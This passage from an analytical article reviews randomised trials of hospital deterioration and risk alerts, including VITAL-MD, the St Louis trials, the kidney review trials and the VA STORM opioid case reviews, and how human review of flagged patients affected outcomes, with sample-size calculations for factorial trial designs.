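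Favourable subgroup findings need the same caution. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a later analysis of the 2015 trial found that older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine were most likely to benefit from an alert. But the trial found no benefit overall, and searching its data for patients who did well will usually turn up some. A hospital could use either the favourable or the unfavourable finding to design a new trial, but neither is a good basis for choosing who gets alerts. A non-teaching hospital that already uses kidney alerts has more reason to act on the unfavourable finding, at least by checking its own death rates, because being wrong about harm has worse consequences.

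### VITAL-MD

The completed trials are only loosely consistent with the idea that alerts work through the actions their recipients can take. In the two trials that reported fewer deaths, patients also received more intensive care. A requirement to respond does not explain the results, because CONCERN did not require staff to respond. The trials also differed in their models, patients and outcomes, so a better test would record what staff did after each alert.

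VITAL-MD is a Korean trial of DeepCARS, a model that Park and colleagues had studied without randomisation. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which four university hospitals switched the model on in random order between April 2025 and March 2026. Kim and colleagues expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

Before each hospital's start date, staff used conventional warning scores while DeepCARS ran silently. Afterward, DeepCARS replaced those scores in the patient record. Each hospital set a threshold that would produce about as many alerts as its old system, and the software suppressed repeat alerts on the same day. The rapid response team reviews patients who have an alert, and following the software's advice to reassess them is optional. The hospitals added no staff but trained nurses, physicians and the response teams.

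In the DeepCARS trial, the same teams answer alerts before and after the change, so the trial estimates the effect of replacing one alert with another, together with the training, in hospitals that already have reviewers. This is narrower than the claim by Kim and colleagues that the trial "isolates the pure effect" of the software from the people and procedures around it. The estimate is close to the alert effect, but it can't show what DeepCARS would do in a hospital without a rapid response team.

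The main outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward among patients whose score crosses the threshold at least once. Secondary outcomes include death in hospital, length of stay, the time from the first alert to an unplanned intensive care transfer, and brain function after an arrest. An arrest counts only if it happens on a general ward and requires resuscitation, so the number of arrests could fall without more patients surviving. The protocol's possible responses to an alert include moving the patient to intensive care, where an arrest no longer counts, and recommending a do-not-resuscitate order. The figures for deaths will therefore be an essential check on any fall in arrests.

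The trial may also be too small. Its target of 7,002 high-risk patients is based on the assumptions that 6.7% would have an arrest under usual care and that DeepCARS would prevent 40% of those arrests. In Park and colleagues' study, only 2.07% of patients whose alerts got no response had an arrest. If the rate under usual care in VITAL-MD were the same and nothing else changed, the chance of detecting a 40% reduction would drop from 80% to roughly one in three. The trial also has only four hospitals, so an unusual winter or a staffing problem at one of them could strongly affect the result.

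The protocol required hospitals to have no previous experience with DeepCARS, but the coordinating hospital, Inha University Hospital, had it on all its general wards in 2023 for the earlier study. Staff there may have kept habits they learned then, which would make the new alert look less useful.

The trial's forms record much of what staff did, including blood tests, oxygen, fluids, intubation and advice by telephone, and their reasons for intervening, such as respiratory distress or sepsis. The researchers will also measure how quickly staff responded and how often they followed the alerts. They hope to identify which actions account for any benefit, but confounding by indication will affect that analysis too.

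The published list has no entry for an alert that the team checked and judged to be false. Unless the hospitals record this elsewhere, a correct dismissal will look the same as an alert that nobody opened. Researchers could still roughly estimate how much the reviewers matter if the rapid response teams have hours off duty, as Inha's did in the earlier study. They could check whether DeepCARS helps less during those hours, although wards also have fewer doctors at night, which could affect the result.

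## Randomised trials that vary the human review

VITAL-MD replaces the alert but keeps each hospital's rapid response team. A trial of human review must instead keep the model and threshold the same and randomise who checks the flagged patients, or whether anyone does.

Researchers can conveniently test human review by hiding the alert from the treating clinicians for all flagged patients and sending it to a dedicated reviewer for a random half. Nobody else sees the alert, as with Kaiser's remote nurses, so the effect of adding the reviewer is the same as the combined effect of the alert and the reviewer. The trial doesn't show what the same reviewer would achieve without the model's list.

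### Ward nurses and a response team in St Louis

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis tested one deterioration model with two kinds of reviewer. *A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) covers eight medical wards during 2011. The researchers paired wards with similar past alert rates and randomly chose one of each pair. On the chosen wards, the software paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, when a patient crossed the alert threshold. The nurse was supposed to assess the patient and phone the physician, or call the rapid response team if the patient was already clearly deteriorating. On the other four wards, the software stored the alerts without notifying anyone.

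| Flagged patients | Nurse paged (1,194) | Alert silent (1,159) | Difference, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 16.1% | 14.3% | 1.8 (−1.1 to 4.7) |
| Died in hospital | 10.6% | 10.1% | 0.5 (−1.9 to 3.0) |

The intervals are calculated from the counts alone and do not account for the randomisation by ward. With only eight wards, the true uncertainty is greater. The researchers did not check whether the nurses made the calls, so nobody knows how often a review took place. The nurses may have examined every patient and changed nothing, or ignored most of the pages.

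The hospital then sent the alerts to people who could do more about them. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (2014), a computer randomised 571 flagged patients on the same eight wards between January and May 2013. For half of them, the alert went to the mobile phone of a rapid response nurse, who had no other patients and was told to respond within 20 minutes. The nurse's team included a resident physician and a respiratory therapist, and could give oxygen, fluids and drugs or move the patient to intensive care. The software hid alerts for the other half from all clinical staff, although ward nurses could still call the same team.

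| | Response nurse alerted (286) | Alert hidden (285) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 17.8% | 18.2% | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.49) |
| Died in hospital | 7.3% | 7.7% | 0.95 (0.51 to 1.76) |
| Ward staff called the team | 19.9% | 16.5% | 1.26 (0.82 to 1.93) |

Patients in the alerted group went home a day sooner on average (8.4 days against 9.4), but this was one of several outcomes and the p-value was 0.038. The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in its main outcome, intensive care transfers, from 20% to 12%, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Even for an effect that large, a conventional two-sided test would have needed about 650 patients. Their target of 514 matches a one-sided test.

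The alerts changed care less than might be expected with response nurses on staff. A nurse telephoned the patient's physician in 28.7% of cases when the alert was shown and 19.6% when it was hidden. Fewer patients in the alerted group started new antibiotics (32.2% against 42.5%), and the researchers could not explain why. The nurse's visit may have spared some patients a drug they did not need, but chance is also a reasonable explanation because the trial compared 17 treatments and other actions.

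Comparing the two trials does not show that the response team did better than the charge nurses, because deaths fell whether or not anyone received the alerts. Among patients whose alerts reached somebody, deaths fell from 10.6% in 2011 to 7.3% in 2013, and among patients with silent alerts they fell from 10.1% to 7.7%. *Mortality and Length of Stay Trends* (Kollef, Heard and colleagues, 2016) found that mortality on these wards declined year by year through 2014.

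Comparing each trial's intervention group with its own control group is fairer. The odds ratio for death was about 1.06 with the charge nurses and 0.95 with the response team. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.89, with a rough interval of 0.45 to 1.76, so the response team could have been much better than the charge nurses or much worse. Nobody randomised patients between the two kinds of reviewer. Usual care had also changed by 2013, when the response team received 415 calls from these wards, up from 121 in 2009.

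### Specialist advice for patients with kidney injury

Aklilu, Menez and colleagues (2024), in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, tested review by a physician and a pharmacist, whom they called the Kidney Action Team. At seven hospitals in Connecticut, Rhode Island and Maryland, the software alerted this team, and never the treating clinicians, when a patient developed kidney injury. Within an hour, the team wrote recommendations on tests, fluids, potassium, acid balance and drugs for patients in both groups, but sent them to the treating clinicians only for the intervention group. The model, alert and chart review were therefore the same in both groups, and the trial measured the effect of delivering the team's advice.

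The advice did not help the 4,003 patients. In the intervention group, 19.8% had worsening kidney injury, needed dialysis or died, compared with 18.4% in the usual care group, a difference of 1.4 percentage points (−1.1 to 3.8).

Rethinking Clinical Trials, a website about research in routine care, reports that clinicians carried out 34% of the specialist team's recommendations within 24 hours when the team sent them, and 24% when it didn't. Sending the advice therefore changed what clinicians did that day for only one recommendation in ten. This was a secondary outcome, and the trial's protocol, *Personalized Recommendations for Acute Kidney Injury (AKI) Care* (Wilson, 2024), shows that the researchers revised the secondary outcomes in May 2024, after follow-up had ended.

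With such weak follow-through, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Suppose each patient had three recommendations, so that the team changed care for at most 30 patients in 100, and suppose each change lowered that patient's risk by a fifth. The rate of bad outcomes would fall from 18.4% to about 17.3%, and a trial of this size would have only about a 15% chance of detecting that drop.

The lack of an effective treatment is probably a bigger problem. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a trial in 2,208 patients, a kidney alert with a care bundle but no review team also changed care without improving outcomes.

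*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (2026) describes a University of Chicago trial that used a machine-learning score to find patients who did not yet have kidney injury but were at high risk of it. ReachMD, a medical news site, reports that the trial randomised 180 adults between 2019 and 2024. In the intervention group, one of five kidney specialists examined the patient and spoke with the treating team within six hours. In the usual care group, a specialist came only if the treating team asked for one.

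This trial is one of the most direct tests of review so far, because the score selected the patients in both groups and only the specialist's visit differed. Early consultation did not improve outcomes, but with about 90 patients in each group, the trial could easily have missed a benefit. If 30% of the usual care group had a bad outcome, consultation would have had to cut that to about 13% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One of the researchers, quoted in Pharmacy Times (2026), wants further studies to establish which medication changes help such patients without causing other harm.

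### Mandatory case review for patients on opioids

The largest of these trials, from the Veterans Health Administration, is the only one to report fewer deaths. The agency's STORM dashboard estimates the risk that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event in the next year. *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* explains that in March 2018 the agency ordered its medical centres to review every patient in the top 1% of risk. A team with expertise in the patient's main problems, such as pain, addiction or mental illness, had to go through the prescriptions and safety measures and agree on a plan.

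The agency later widened the order to the top 5%, and randomised 140 centres to make this change in either the 11th or the 17th month of the trial. The analysis covered the 44,042 patients between the top 1% and the top 5%, the only ones whose status changed. The dashboard showed their estimated risk both before and after the change. At each centre, the change both required review of these patients and relabelled them as "very high" risk on the dashboard. The trial therefore comes close to measuring the effect of review, but a doctor could also react to the new label without any review.

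| Within 127 days | Before widening (32,197) | After widening (11,845) | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded case review | 4.2% | 29.8% | 5.1 (3.6 to 7.2) |
| Died from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

The trial found no significant change in its main outcomes, which were nine kinds of harm including overdoses, falls and suicide-related events. In both groups, 12.2% of patients had at least one. The researchers suggest that patients who had a review may have seen doctors more often, so more of their accidents and overdoses were recorded. That would not affect the count of deaths. However, the researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial started. As in the SCREEN sepsis trial, the benefit appears only after adjustment for time and other differences.

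It is also hard to explain how case review could have saved so many people. Seven in ten patients had no recorded review even though the order covered them. At a death rate of 6.7%, an odds ratio of 0.78 means about 1.4 fewer deaths per 100 patients. The raw figures imply about 26 extra reviews per 100 patients. If those 26 people had an average risk, fewer than two would have died without a review, so the reviews would have had to prevent about four in five of those deaths. The adjusted odds ratio for review implies only about 14 extra reviews. At the same average risk, fewer than one of those 14 people would have died without a review, so the reviews could not account for the whole reduction even if they prevented every death.

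The reviewed patients may have been at much higher risk than the rest, or teams may have discussed some cases without recording it. The label itself may also have prompted doctors to act. After the widening, patients received on average 0.5 more safety measures (0.39 to 0.61), such as a naloxone kit to reverse an overdose, a drug test or a suicide safety plan. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. At an odds ratio of 0.94, the weak end of the interval, the order would have prevented about 0.4 deaths per 100 patients, which fits the number of reviews much better.

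Another difficulty is that most of the deaths must have had causes other than overdose or suicide. Patients in this group had a predicted risk of 6% to 17% a year for any overdose or suicide-related event, fatal or not, which is about 2% to 6% over 127 days, and most such events are not fatal. Case review might still have prevented some deaths from other causes, for example by alerting a doctor to a neglected heart or lung condition, but that was not its purpose.

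The order to review cases may have harmed some patients with opioid use disorder. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (2023) describes a later analysis of deaths in this group during the trial. Darius Rastegar, a physician who commented on the analysis, notes that mortality rose with case review among newly diagnosed patients. He suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced these patients' opioids too quickly, or that the centres had too little support to offer them. This subgroup result may be due to chance, but the mechanism is plausible because a patient who suddenly loses a prescription may turn to more dangerous drugs.

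In a second randomisation, the agency varied only the pressure to carry out reviews. Half of the centres received a version of the 2018 order that warned of extra support and oversight if they completed too few reviews. *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* gives the required rate as 97%. If the warning led to more reviews, researchers could use it as an instrument to estimate how reviews affect patients. The warning should meet the third condition for an instrument better than an alert does, because a letter to managers is unlikely to affect patients except through how the centre handles case reviews.

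### Pop-ups and icons for suicide risk

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, kept the model and the reviewers the same and randomised how strongly the software prompted a review. The trial took place in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics, which did not routinely screen every patient for suicide risk. The model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days, and visits by patients with a risk of at least 2% entered the trial. The clinician saw a pop-up and an icon in half of these visits and only the icon in the other half.

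| | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Assessment recorded in the notes | 22% | 4% |

The odds ratio for deciding to assess the patient was 17.7 (6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, but the rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up as with the passive icon, which hardly ever led to a review. After 58 of the 121 decisions to assess a patient in response to the pop-up, the notes contained no record of an assessment, though some clinicians may have asked about suicide without writing it down.

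The trial can't show whether the extra assessments protected anyone, since the researchers found no suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thinking in either group in the 30 days after the visits. The average predicted risk of about 3.4% implies about 20 attempts in 596 visits, so finding none is surprising. The researchers may have missed some attempts because the patients got care elsewhere or not at all, but the model probably also overestimated the risk in these clinics. If so, the pop-up interrupted clinicians mostly for patients who were in little danger.

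A larger trial may provide evidence on outcomes. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a plan to introduce a suicide-risk model for behavioural health patients in three large health systems. In usual care, the suicide-risk check may end if a patient denies suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire or doesn't fill it in, and the model could flag some of these patients for a full assessment. Because the trial adds an alert to an existing review process, it will provide better evidence on the effect of the alert than on the effect of review.

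### Why more review seldom meant better outcomes

In most of these trials, the added review changed care for only a small minority of patients, so a detectable fall in deaths was unlikely however skilled the reviewers were.

Reviewers with little authority depend on someone else to act. The St Louis charge nurses had to telephone a physician, and the Kidney Action Team could only write notes. The St Louis response team had more authority and could examine patients, treat them and move them to intensive care, but the trial still detected no effect on deaths. The patients were deteriorating for many different reasons, which the team first had to identify. Reviewers can more easily use their authority to help patients when the next step is obvious. In the emergency department trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, for instance, the pharmacist who received the sepsis alert knew that the patient probably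 needed antibiotics.

Among St Louis patients who later moved to intensive care, the alert came a median of about 26 hours before the move in 2011 and 27 hours before it in 2013, so lack of time doesn't explain the results there. Earlier review didn't improve outcomes in the Chicago trial either, though that trial was too small to be conclusive. The kidney trials seem to have lacked an effective treatment, which better reviewers can't supply.

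The opioid trial only partly fits these explanations. Its reviewers had treatments to offer and months in which to use them, and deaths fell, but most patients never had the review. The explanations are also only informed guesses, because they come from comparing trials that differ in their patients, models and reviewers. A hospital could test whether the reviewer's authority matters by randomising flagged patients between a nurse who may order treatment under a protocol and one who may only telephone a physician.

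### A trial that crosses the alert with review

None of these trials fills all four cells of the table that defines the package, alert and review effects. A two-by-two trial would, by randomising wards to one of four arrangements:

| | No dedicated reviewer | Dedicated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Alert off | Usual care | A nurse makes rounds and chooses whose charts to check |
| Alert on | The treating clinician receives the alert | The treating clinician and the nurse both receive it, and the nurse must check the chart and follow up |

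Researchers would use silent scores to find comparable patients in all four groups. The nurse would need the same hours and powers whether the alert was on or off; otherwise, the trial would mix the effect of the alert with the effect of extra staff. She should also record every alert she dismisses.

It would be easier to randomise individual patients and send the nurse to flagged patients without telling the treating clinician about the alert. But the nurse would see the alert in every case, so the trial would address the different, though useful, question of whether the treating clinician also needs to see it.

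The interaction, which saves 15 lives per 1,000 patients in the invented four-cell example, is calculated from the death rates of all four groups:

interaction = (both) − (alert only) − (review only) + (neither)

An interaction is much harder to detect than a main effect, which is the effect of one part averaged over the presence and absence of the other. Suppose each of the four groups has n patients and a risk of death p, so that each group's death rate has a variance of v/n, where v = p(1 − p). The estimated main effect of review is the average death rate of two groups minus the average of the other two. Averaging halves each group's contribution, which quarters its variance, so the estimate has a variance of v/n. The estimate of the interaction adds and subtracts all four death rates in full, so its variance is 4v/n and its standard error is twice as large. Because the standard error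 shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, the trial needs four times as many patients to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size.

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with a conventional two-sided test, the number of patients per group is about:

- main effect: 7.85 × v ÷ d²
- interaction: 4 × 7.85 × v ÷ d²

The average risk of death in the invented example is about 19%, so v is about 0.153. With d at 15 deaths per 1,000, or 0.015, the totals are as follows:

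| What the trial should detect | Flagged patients needed |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 15 deaths per 1,000 | about 21,000 |
| Interaction of 15 deaths per 1,000 | about 85,000 |

These totals assume that researchers randomise individual patients. If they randomised wards instead, with a design effect of 2, they would need about 170,000 flagged patients to detect the interaction. Kaiser's 21 hospitals, with about 16,000 alerts a year, would take more than ten years to reach that number. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as long.

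A hospital that already has an alert can run a cheaper trial by leaving the alert on for everybody and randomising only whether patients also get the dedicated reviewer. In the invented example, adding review to the alert lowers deaths from 195 to 170 per 1,000, and a two-group trial could detect this with about 7,500 individually randomised patients. The trial would not show what the alert contributes, but a hospital that plans to keep its alert on doesn't need to know that.

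Researchers are already running factorial trials of alerts, although not this one. Columbia University has completed a trial of a rule-based sepsis alert. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* lists 25,668 patients, randomised to no alert, an alert to the nurse, an alert to the prescribing clinician, or alerts to both. Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* lists 12,284 patients in a companion trial on the wards. According to MedPath, that trial's main outcome is whether patients receive the one-hour sepsis bundle within three hours.

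The Columbia trials can show whether alerting the nurse adds anything once the prescriber has been alerted. However, they add no dedicated reviewer, and every recipient also gets a message, so they compare routes for an alert and don't separate the effect of the alert from that of its review. The registered criteria exclude patients from prescriber alerts if their treatment has already been ordered, and from nurse alerts if it has been completed. Unless the researchers apply the same exclusions to all four groups, the groups will contain different kinds of patients.

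The University of Maryland's trial is larger still. Its ClinicalTrials.gov entry, NCT06779617, reproduced in *Sepsis Early Prediction System Score (SEPSys Score) and RESCUE Score*, gives a target of 150,000 participants and a factorial stepped-wedge design. The trial was recruiting in May 2026. Its two factors are a score for the risk of sepsis within four hours and a score for the risk of deterioration (cardiac arrest, death, an unplanned move to intensive care or a rapid response call) over the same period. The factorial design means the trial can test whether the two scores work better together than separately.

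MedPath's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* describes a trial that aims to make clinicians more aware of a patient's risk and leaves them to judge what to do. The trial does not randomise their review. Its main outcome, Syfrah reports, is the time from a raised score to the next measurement of vital signs such as heart rate or blood pressure. This will show whether the scores bring staff to the bedside sooner, but not whether they change anything else about the patient's care.
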